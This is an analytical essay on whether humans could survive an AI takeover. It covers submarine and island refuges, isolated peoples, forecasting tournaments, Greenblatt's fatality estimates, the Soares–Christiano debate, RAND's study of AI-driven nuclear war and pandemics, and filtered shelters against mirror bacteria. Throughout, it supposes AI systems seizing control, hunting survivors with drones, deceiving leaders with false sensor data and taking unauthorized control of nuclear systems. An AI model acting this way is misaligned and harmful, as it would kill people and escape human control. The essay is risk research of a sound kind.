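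The reactor gives off antineutrinos, which shielding cannot block, but almost all of them pass through detectors too. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, modelled a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar. A submarine passing at 18 knots would produce about 1.6 detected events on average, and an alarm set at two events would catch roughly half of such passages. Covering the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to a similar standard would take about 133 of these detectors. The signal is roughly proportional to the square of the boat's speed, so the same passage at four knots would produce only about 0.08 events. This method is therefore unlikely to detect a slow refuge in the open ocean.

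Submarines are much easier to find in port than underwater. Stefanick assumes that satellites can see any submarine that is in port or on the surface. During the Cold War, American attack submarines waited outside Soviet bases and followed missile submarines out to sea. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

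Communication is another risk, because seawater blocks nearly all radio waves. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026) explains that very low frequencies reach only a few tens of metres down, and that sending them takes antennas kilometres long. A submarine can listen with an antenna towed at shallow depth, but to transmit by radio it needs a mast or buoy at the surface, where others may pick up the signal. After an AI takeover, the large transmitters on land might be silent. Even listening could be dangerous, since the AI might control the transmitters and order the boats home.

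### The argument over transparent oceans

Strategists have argued for years about whether new technology will make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines can no longer hide. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that countering new detection methods might prove impossible.

The recent case that the oceans are becoming transparent rests mainly on combining many sensors. Graham and Singer describe a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. In anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared air and sea tracks and data on weather and water conditions in real time. According to Asia Times, David Stupples thinks AI could merge such data into one picture, work without tiring and learn to predict where submarines will go. An article published by City St George's, a London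 university, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Briefly's *Billion-dollar coffins?* notes, however, that many of the reported breakthroughs are speculative and that most come from China, which has an interest in making its rivals doubt their submarines.

The sceptics have looked at the individual technologies in more detail. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) found that AI applied to passive sonar is the only technology in the debate that improves detection, and that it does so gradually. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

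Stefanick explains why better software may not be enough to find submarines. A search of a large, noisy sea involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound comes from a submarine. Software that is too sensitive is swamped by false alarms, but lowering its sensitivity makes it miss quiet boats. Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its target however much computing power it has. Climate change may also make submarines harder to detect. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* summarizes modelling by NATO scientists in which warmer water sharply shortens sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

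Most underwater drones are limited by their batteries, and they struggle to send data through water. Furgolle calls the technology for fully autonomous operations "embryonic", though batteries are getting cheaper and endurance is likely to keep rising. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argued that making even part of the ocean transparent would probably take an enormous number of vehicles. A witness told the UK Parliament that a NASA project's layered sensors could detect everything in a small area of coastal water, but that nobody could do the same across a whole ocean.

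The sceptics have the better evidence on the question these writers are asking, but their forecasts assume that people keep developing sensors at about the usual pace. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make it practical for one country to destroy nearly all of another's nuclear forces, including submarines. The argument is speculative, but an AI able to take over the world would presumably be good at engineering.

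### A hunt with no deadline

The debate is about nuclear deterrence, and hunting submarines used as refuges is easier in several ways. A country planning a first strike has to locate nearly every enemy missile submarine at about the same time, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. An AI looking for survivors could find the submarines one by one, over years. If its drones carried warheads, they could attack a submarine on finding it and would not need to follow it for weeks, which drones do badly.

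Stefanick's confidence rests partly on navies guarding their own submarines with aircraft, mines, decoys and seabed sensors, but few of these protections would still work after an AI takeover. Merchant shipping would also have stopped, removing much of the noise that hides a submarine. The AI could learn from naval records how many submarines were missing. Stefanick lists reliable knowledge of the number of targets among the things that make tracking easier, and an AI searching for unknown bunkers would not have it.

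A simple model shows how much time matters. If *n* drones move at speed *v*, each detecting any submarine within a strip of width *w*, and the submarine wanders at random in an area *A*, the chance of finding it by time *t* is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*nwvt*/*A*)

Suppose the area is 50 million square kilometres, about a seventh of the world's ocean, and each drone moves at 5 km/h and can detect a submarine up to 500 metres away on either side.

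| Drones in the water | Found within 205 days | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 35% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | almost certain |
| 10,000 | 99% | almost certain | almost certain |

The numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions behind them favor the searcher. Real drones would raise false alarms and spend time recharging, and a crew that heard them coming could move away. But doubling the detection range would halve the number of drones needed. The model still suggests that a fleet too small to threaten a submarine on patrol could seriously endanger one that had to hide for years.

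### When the crew needs land

The longest recent patrols show that present submarines are far from being able to operate independently for years. A British Vanguard-class boat returned in April 2026 after 205 days at sea, a record according to Forces News' *Record-breakers*. That is more than twice the three months that Turchin and Green gave as the longest known time underwater, but time at sea can include time on the surface. The food stores were reportedly designed for three or four months. On a patrol that ended in March 2025, a British submarine probably surfaced several times to take on supplies, according to Militarnyi's *British Nuclear Sub HMS Vanguard Returns After Record 204-Day Patrol*.

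*‘Serious Loss Of Life’ Feared By Medics*, in EurAsian Times, describes reports of rationing on a patrol in 2024, although the Royal Navy denied any shortage. Patrols have become longer because the fleet is wearing out. According to UK Defence Journal, repairs to ageing boats take longer than planned, so other boats have to stay at sea to cover for them, and unexpected defects become more frequent. A submarine used as a refuge would face the same defects with no dockyard to repair them.

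Wear would also make a submarine easier to find. Quiet machinery depends on skilled maintenance, and a boat with worn bearings and a fouled hull is likely to be louder in its fifth year than in its first. The crew would have to return to land to fix this. They could use a sheltered bay instead of a large naval base, but they would still be on the surface, probably for weeks, exposed to any satellites the AI had.

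Long isolation would also wear down the crew. Navies normally relieve a crew after a few months, and no replacements would be coming. Turchin and Green are reassured that no mass psychosis is known to have occurred on submarines, but those crews expected to go home. An ark with thousands of people and its own farms would need less from the shore. However, it would be perhaps twenty times the size of the largest Russian submarines, and its whole population could be found at once.

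### Which hostile systems a submarine could outlast

Turchin and Green called refuges only a "Plan B" and thought that friendly AI and international cooperation would do more good. They put the chance that a submarine refuge would secure human survival at 1 to 10%, depending on the event. They did not present submarines as an answer to advanced AI, and they regarded malicious superintelligence as always an overkill scenario. Turchin later said that underwater drones could hunt submarines, and in the *AI 2027* scenario, sailors on submarines are among the last people drones kill.

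They did describe one AI catastrophe that a submarine might survive, in which a computer virus with some elements of AI makes military drones, household robots and self-driving cars attack people everywhere. Submarines wait in remote, deep water until energy and manufacturing fail and the attack dies out. A submarine is well suited to this kind of failing system because its crew is already far away and largely cut off from infected networks. The crew of an existing submarine could wait only months for the machines to stop, while a well-stocked conversion could allow about five years.

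If the AI were indifferent to humans, the sea would protect a submarine's crew from heat and dilute poisons for a time, but Turchin and Green accept that the plan makes sense only if some habitable land survives. In a pandemic made with AI's help, a crew that had sailed before the outbreak would be uninfected. They would be in danger once their food ran out, which on today's boats could happen while the disease was still spreading ashore.

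## Islands, isolated peoples and the hope of being left alone

Islanders, desert herders and forest peoples already live in remote places, so nothing would have to be built for them, and some of them could live without the outside world for generations. But they are not hidden, because anyone with satellite pictures can count their houses and fields. After an AI takeover, their survival would depend on whether the AI had a reason to kill them and on what its other activities did to the places where they live.

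### What an island protects against

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green start from roughly a million islands and look for the few where a group could survive for a very long time. A suitable island is several thousand kilometres from large settlements, away from shipping lanes and preferably without an airport. It has fertile land, fresh water, a harbour, its own sources of energy and high ground in case of tsunamis. Ideally, 100 to 1,000 people already live there, because empty islands usually lack the buildings and equipment survivors need and crowded ones are harder to govern and quarantine.

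One favoured refuge is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 km from Réunion, and the return trip by ship takes 28 days. The main island covers about 7,000 square kilometres, stays above freezing most of the time and has some 3,000 sheep. About 45 people live at a scientific station there. Kerguelen's main drawback is that it has no large trees, so survivors might be unable to build ships and leave.

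Islands have a good record of protecting people from disease. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they enforced a quarantine. Islands have been less reliable as hiding places. Germany used remote islands in the Arctic and the Southern Ocean as secret bases during the Second World War, and the Allies sent cruisers all the way to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there.

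Turchin and Green give two reasons why islanders might survive hostile machines. One applies to a failing system, such as the infected drones that a submarine might outlast. The drones cannot reach a remote island that has no robots of its own, and the islanders survive while the machines run out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. This argument is the stronger of the two because it assumes only that the machines have a short range and a limited life.

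A hostile AI might also leave small groups in remote places alone if they posed no immediate risk to its interests, because finding and killing them would take too many resources. Turchin and Green add that the AI's calculation could change over time.

### Ranking the islands

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, compared 20 sovereign island states in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), scoring them in nine areas that affect resilience, including location, population and resources. They considered only states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. According to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020), Wilson wanted a population with enough technical skill to repopulate the Earth after a disaster, which a smaller island might lack even if its people survived. Australia came first, New Zealand was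 close behind and Iceland was third, with the rest well behind, according to New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa's ark*.

A later ranking used 14 factors, including education, military capability and health security. Newswise lists its top five as Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba. Boyd and Wilson compared the ranking with the first months of COVID-19 and found that the number of visitors an island receives and its distance from the nearest landmass both mattered.

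Boyd and Wilson then turned to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (2022), they took each country's food production, subtracted the losses that climate and crop models predict, and excluded every island left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 island nations met that threshold in the preprint: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could have fed another 85 million people. Australia again ranked first on the average of 13 resilience factors, and New Zealand ranked second.

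Boyd and Wilson were less optimistic about what would follow. New Zealand depends on trade for much of its fuel and for parts it cannot make. Without them, its farms, power grid and transport could fail one after another until the country was living at roughly an eighteenth-century level. They think that they and other researchers may have given trade too little weight in earlier work on island refuges.

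None of these rankings is about AI, and several of their factors might count against a country in an AI catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson give credit for the share of people who use the internet, which is 99% in Iceland. Quarantining ships would not help if an AI were already running on the island's computers. They also give credit for manufacturing and for energy, of which Australia produces more than three times what it uses. Factories, engineers and spare energy give a country the best chance of rebuilding civilization, but they also make it the one most worth seizing and most able to fight back. *No Place to Hide?*, which draws on 152 documents, found that many of the things that make a place resilient to ordinary catastrophes also conflict with each other, and that no place is resilient to every hazard the paper covers.

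### Peoples who live apart

Small, isolated societies have few of these attractions. Beckstead took his figure of more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples from the advocacy organization Survival International. Most of these groups have met outsiders at least once, and outsiders have sometimes oppressed them. They are vulnerable to common diseases, but those diseases seldom reach them, and they know how to live without modern technology.

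Turchin and Green discuss the best-known case, North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. Its people, who probably number fewer than a hundred, try to kill anyone who approaches. They apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed, and if the rest of humanity disappeared they might go on living as before.

Such groups are easy to find from the air. Satellite images revealed an unknown group in the Javari Valley, in the Brazilian Amazon, and aircraft then confirmed three clearings and four large communal dwellings, with fields of maize and bananas (Malik, 2011, *no contact*). About 200 people are thought to live there. Funai, Brazil's agency for indigenous peoples, did not go in, because its policy is to avoid contact.

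This group now stays isolated because Brazil, a much more powerful society, has decided to leave it alone. Brazil knows where the group lives and could reach it within days. Remote communities would likewise need an AI to leave them alone, whether by policy or out of indifference.

### The argument that an AI would not bother

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the fullest case for such indifference. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. Participants forecast individually, discussed their forecasts in teams and explained their reasoning in writing. Good explanations could win prizes.

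The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used what it calls reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored well if that prediction was right. This encourages careful work, but it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may all be wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the median forecasts for AI risk from a forecasting tournament, alongside those for other risks. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

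| By 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens (superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column is crude, since it divides one median by another, but the difference is large. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than one caused by AI, but they thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to go on to kill nearly everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* that this is because an AI can hunt down the survivors.

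Many forecasters doubted that an AI would hunt down every remote group. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted groups, and that 5,000 is a very small number. Another argued that even an AI trying to turn everything into paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw materials, and that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would not treat villagers as a threat. A third compared remote tribes to raccoons, which nobody would expect an AI to exterminate. These teams saw the effort of hunting people down as a reason to expect some survivors.

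The argument is reasonable but limited. Vermeer points out that an attacker would have to deal separately with communities that isolate themselves, and the argument is that it may have no reason to. But if only the uncontacted groups survived, there would be little margin for further deaths. If half of ten thousand people died of disease or hunger, the population would soon meet the tournament's definition of extinction. The argument also covers only deliberate killing, and some participants saw that an AI could kill people as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding. Another noted that computers work best in the cold, so a planet managed to suit them might be too cold for people.

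### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the participants had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard that month. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their opinions about extinction, so these errors do not show that they were wrong about remote islands.

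However, expectations about the speed of progress affected the extinction forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the other group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. One of their main disagreements was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced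 AI. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, population collapse and widespread misery.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey, from May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The survey does not cover a collapse to the last 5,000 survivors.

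### When the factories grow

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, published on AISafety.info, a website run by volunteers and specialists, replies directly to the tournament's argument. It accepts that an AI might not deliberately attack remote peoples, at least until they began to rebuild civilization, but argues that industrial expansion could still threaten them. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and some people are immune to a pandemic, but an industrial economy can keep growing until it runs short of matter and energy. Along the way it might cover the land with power plants and data centres, heat the surface, block the sunlight or take the planet apart for raw materials.

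Heat alone would be enough, and some arithmetic shows how soon. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and human energy use is around 20 terawatts. If an AI's power supply starts at today's level *P*₀ and doubles every *d* years, it reaches a level *P* after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*P*/*P*₀)

Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Fusion reactors, or satellites that beam energy down, would add to the heat the Earth already gets from the Sun.

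| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power | Doublings from today | Eventual warming, very roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 terawatts | 6 | 2 °C |
| 10% | 12,000 terawatts | 9 | 20 °C |
| 100% | 120,000 terawatts | 13 | the oceans boil away |

At 2% growth a year, nine doublings of the economy take about three centuries. If robots built more robots and the economy doubled every year, nine doublings would take nine years. The oceans would delay the warming somewhat, and an AI that collected its energy from sunlight on the ground would add less heat, but it would need the land. The figures in the table don't depend on malice, so an island that an AI had no reason to attack could still become uninhabitable within its inhabitants' lifetimes.

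Turchin and Green thought people on a mountainous polar island might survive a median surface temperature of about 50 °C, provided the warming was brief and the climate later recovered. An economy that kept growing would prevent that recovery.

The AISafety.info article explicitly assumes that the AI has uncontested control, isn't stopped partway, and cares only about something alien. It allows that people might survive if the AI ended up caring about them "just a little bit". People who have tried to estimate the number of dead disagree mainly about how likely that is and whether a little would be enough.

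### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt set out the most detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by Redwood Research, an organization that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Assuming that a takeover has happened, he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25% and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

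Greenblatt agrees with AISafety.info that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks even an extremely weak motive could be enough to save them, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. Working around people would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose some resources during the delay because the expansion of the universe is always carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what it would eventually control.

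Next he estimates the chance that the AI has at least this weak motive, and guesses 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a weak motive fails to save people, which gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly 70% for a motive that exists and suffices. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal more than this, which would overcome most of the obstacles and reduces the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

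Greenblatt then adds two other ways in which people could die.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion has not killed everyone |

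The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll is about half of all people.

Living on a distant island might protect someone from the takeover, since a weak AI that needed to kill large numbers of people would target cities and armies. It would not protect them from industrial expansion, and it would offer little protection from an AI that actively wanted people dead. On these numbers, if the island gave complete protection against the takeover and none against the other two causes, an islander's risk of death would be about a third, compared with about a half for everyone else.

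### Whether an AI would pay

Greenblatt gives two kinds of reason why an AI might accept the small loss involved in keeping humans alive. It might care slightly about people because of its training, or someone else might make it worthwhile. For example, the AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. It might also engage in what philosophers call acausal trade, treating humans well on the theory that beings it could never contact, but who reason in the same way, will then do something it values. Or it might suspect that it was inside a simulation whose makers were testing its behaviour.

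He also lists ways a weak motive could fail. For an impatient AI, a month's delay might be a much greater loss than a millionth of everything it wanted. Several AIs might be racing to build industry, so that any that slowed down would lose its share to the others. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive. People and organizations are bad at carrying out tiny tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, although Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial project might be better at this.

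The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that the AI cares at all. A commenter on the notes accepted most of the reasoning but put that chance at only 10 to 15%. The commenter gave about 1% to care that came from training, because training that went well enough to produce it would probably have prevented the takeover. Most of the rest was for aliens. If 12% replaces 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that a weak motive exists and suffices falls from about 70% to about 10%, which makes extinction the likely outcome. Nobody has a good way to measure this number in today's systems, let alone in an AI capable of taking over the world.

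### The case for extinction

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think extinction is much more likely than Greenblatt does. MIRI researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gives three reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would still kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival.

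Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Horses survive today largely because some people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them, but Soares thinks that getting an extremely capable AI to care even a tiny bit, after it has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

The energy in living things is the weakest of the three reasons. Soares recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. By that figure, an AI that burned everything alive would gain about as much energy as it could collect from ten days of sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training from human feedback, replied that this was a rounding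 error.

Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%, much lower than Soares did. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on things they care little about, such as the welfare of animals they will never see. He thought the more likely causes of death were a war between AIs that had to grab resources quickly, a weak AI that could win only by killing people, or an AI that disliked having humans around.

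Soares conceded part of this. He had been answering people who thought even an utterly indifferent AI would leave them alone, and he did not rule out with high confidence a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. But he expected a single AI to win quickly, which would make the drawn-out wars that worried Christiano less likely.

The danger of a rival AI matters most for islands, because it applies to some of the places in this section and not others. The people of North Sentinel will not build a superintelligence, but Australia might, given time. An AI that acted only to prevent a rival could ignore the Sentinelese but would have to do something about the countries that Boyd and Wilson rank highest. Another participant in the discussion answered that the AI would not need to kill the people there, since several AI guards for every human would take a negligible share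 of its resources. People guarded this way could survive but not recover, so the island would not be a refuge in the full sense.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

A critic of Greenblatt's estimate argued in 2026 that it gives too much weight to outcomes in the middle. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down deaths in an epidemic until they overflow, and an army may protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. The critic compared the range of outcomes with that of air accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

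The critic estimates a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo. These figures include futures in which AI doesn't take over. If it does, the critic expects about 89% of people to die.

The point about sudden failure is persuasive for cities, which depend on hospitals, power and deliveries, but less so for people who already live without them. Everyone on an aircraft hits the ground at the same speed, whereas people are spread over the whole planet and vary enormously in how exposed they are. That variety produces Hanson's gradual decline in survivors. The argument from resistance also hardly applies to small isolated groups, who might not know that a war was going on.

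Industrial expansion restores the all-or-nothing pattern, however, because if it makes the planet too hot for people, no island will be habitable. The critic also doubts that an AI would weigh gains and losses as calmly as Greenblatt supposes, since current systems that defy people are often irrational or deliberately malicious when they do so. An AI like that might use far more resources to kill the last islanders than it could ever lose by leaving them alive.

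### People in the AI's own shelter

An AI with a weak motive to keep humans alive would not necessarily keep the Earth as it is. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks scanning would use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping bodies alive would take more, and preserving the planet more again, though still probably less than a billionth.

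The power needed for a shelter supports the claim that an AI could easily spare the resources, but only later in its expansion. Growing food under lamps takes about 10 kilowatts per person, so feeding eight billion people this way would take roughly 80 terawatts. That is about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, a trivial amount for an AI that had spread through the solar system, but four times as much as the whole world uses now. An AI that ruined the farmland early in its expansion might be unable to feed everyone even if it tried. Feeding 150 people would take only about 1.5 megawatts, less than a ten-millionth of present energy use. At that stage, the way to keep humans alive with the least energy would be to save a few people and let the rest die.

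Such a shelter would have many of the features refuge designers want, including independence from the surface and supplies that last indefinitely. The occupants would not have to hide from the AI, because it would be housing them. But they would depend on it to let them stay and to build anywhere else they could live, so humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe even though it had avoided extinction.

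The occupants might not remain recognizably human. Soares notes that people preserving nature might well alter it, for instance to end wild animals' suffering, and that an AI that cared about something like humans might similarly keep an altered copy of them. He counts that as death. Greenblatt also counts drastic changes made without a person's informed consent as death, but not a brain scan that the person accepts. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities of extinction.

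## The RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, assumed that an AI wanted every human dead and asked whether it could succeed. They set aside the question of what an AI would want after a takeover, which is the main disagreement between Greenblatt and his critics.

The RAND team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team then tried to refute it. A scenario in which civilization collapsed or almost everyone died would not be enough. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers that many people already see as threats to the species: nuclear war, pathogens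 and climate change.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because unclear evidence isn't enough to reject it. The failure to refute it therefore tells us little about how likely extinction is. The study's findings on each danger are more useful, because they suggest who would still be alive afterwards and what would still threaten them.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all, because people live in too many places to target. Burning the most fuel-dense areas on the planet would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Crops and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, so each warhead would have to contaminate about 4,000 square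 kilometres, with no overlap.

The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might build AI into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or an AI might gain unauthorized control of nuclear systems. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. That fits Boyd and Wilson's work on nuclear winter, which expected Australia to have food to spare even in the worst case. Even so, a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction.

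### Pandemics

Vermeer's team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people alive, far more than the few thousand Vermeer thinks could revive the species.

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of ten million |
|---|---|---|
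| 99% | 82 million | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 10 |

If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people, the survivors in a large city could find one another and start again. If it killed 99.9999%, there would still be enough people in the world for a viable population, but most would be alone or nearly so.

The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. An attacker would then have to reach isolated communities one by one. Some live apart already, and many more would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. More generally, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

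Isolation works only if it begins before the infection arrives, which is why Jebari wanted a crew inside the refuge at all times. RAND's researchers could not determine whether the pandemic scenario was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out. They noted that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on population centres that had survived a pandemic. Such strikes would do more damage to surviving towns than to small groups scattered over mountains and islands.

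A later RAND report lists nine ways governments and companies can reduce the danger and describes biological weapons made with AI's help as potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### Shelters with filtered air

Distance would protect people less well against an organism that persisted in soil, water and dust. Mirror bacteria are the example that most worries some biosecurity researchers. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and human immune defences might not work against them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who funds biosecurity work, warns in *The four pillars* that in the worst case mirror bacteria could kill people, animals and plants worldwide.

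A few people have begun building shelters against such threats. Briefly's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker* summarizes a Business Insider story about an AI researcher, called Henry, who sees a 50% chance that AI will threaten all human life within a few years. Henry builds shelters from a pressurized tent, air filters and supplies costing less than $10,000. Holistic News, covering the same story, mentions a bunker on sale for $39,000.

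Ulrik Horn, who has started a company to sell such shelters, describes one in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000*. A fan blows outside air through several filters in a row and into a plastic bubble. The pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole and keeps particles from drifting in. The bubble stands inside a garage, barn or warehouse, which shields it from the wind.

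Horn wanted no more than a 1% chance that even one organism would get in during a year with four people inside. Four people would need about 58,000 cubic metres of air over the year, which Horn rounded up to 100,000. At ten million organisms per cubic metre, about the highest level recorded in dust storms, that air would carry 10¹² organisms into the filters. To meet the 1% limit, the filters could let through no more than one in 10¹⁴.

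A standard high-efficiency filter lets through about one particle in 2,000. If *n* of them in a row worked independently, the share getting through would be

(1/2,000)ⁿ

and five filters would be enough. Real filters do worse than this, partly because the particles that slip through one filter tend to be those that the next one also catches poorly. During the Cold War, plants that handled plutonium cleaned their exhaust air with filters in series. Tests at the Los Alamos laboratory found that about one particle in 10¹² got through on average, and one in 10¹⁰ in the worst case. In Horn's dust-storm conditions, these filters would let in about one organism a year on average and a hundred at worst. Horn is fairly certain that the method can meet the higher standard, but these tests fell short of it.

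There is less evidence that positive pressure keeps particles out. Horn found no experiments at this level of protection and relied on calculations and the opinion of a cleanroom engineer, who thought no particle could enter against the airflow.

Horn's strict standard is based on the assumption that a single organism could kill everyone inside. Snyder-Beattie's goal for ordinary buildings is much lower, a thousandfold to hundred-thousandfold reduction. A cheap conversion could save many lives if people can tolerate some exposure, but otherwise it might only delay their deaths.

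Converting a whole house is harder than it sounds. *Surviving mirror life*, by a specialist who has tested thousands of buildings for leaks, suggests keeping the air inside about 25 pascals above the pressure outside. Wind exerts a pressure of roughly

*p* = ½*ρv*²

where *ρ* is the density of air and *v* the wind speed. A wind of 23 km/h can therefore push with 25 pascals, and one of 46 km/h with 100, although walls and corners change the exact figure. Houses in windy places would need more pressure, and the specialist wants field tests before anyone relies on the method.

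Houses also leak. The table converts the specialist's measurements, taken at 50 pascals, to 25 pascals with a standard approximation.

| Space | Filtered air needed per minute |
|---|---|
| Typical unsealed house in the northeastern United States | about 72 cubic metres |
| The same house after careful sealing | 48–54 cubic metres |
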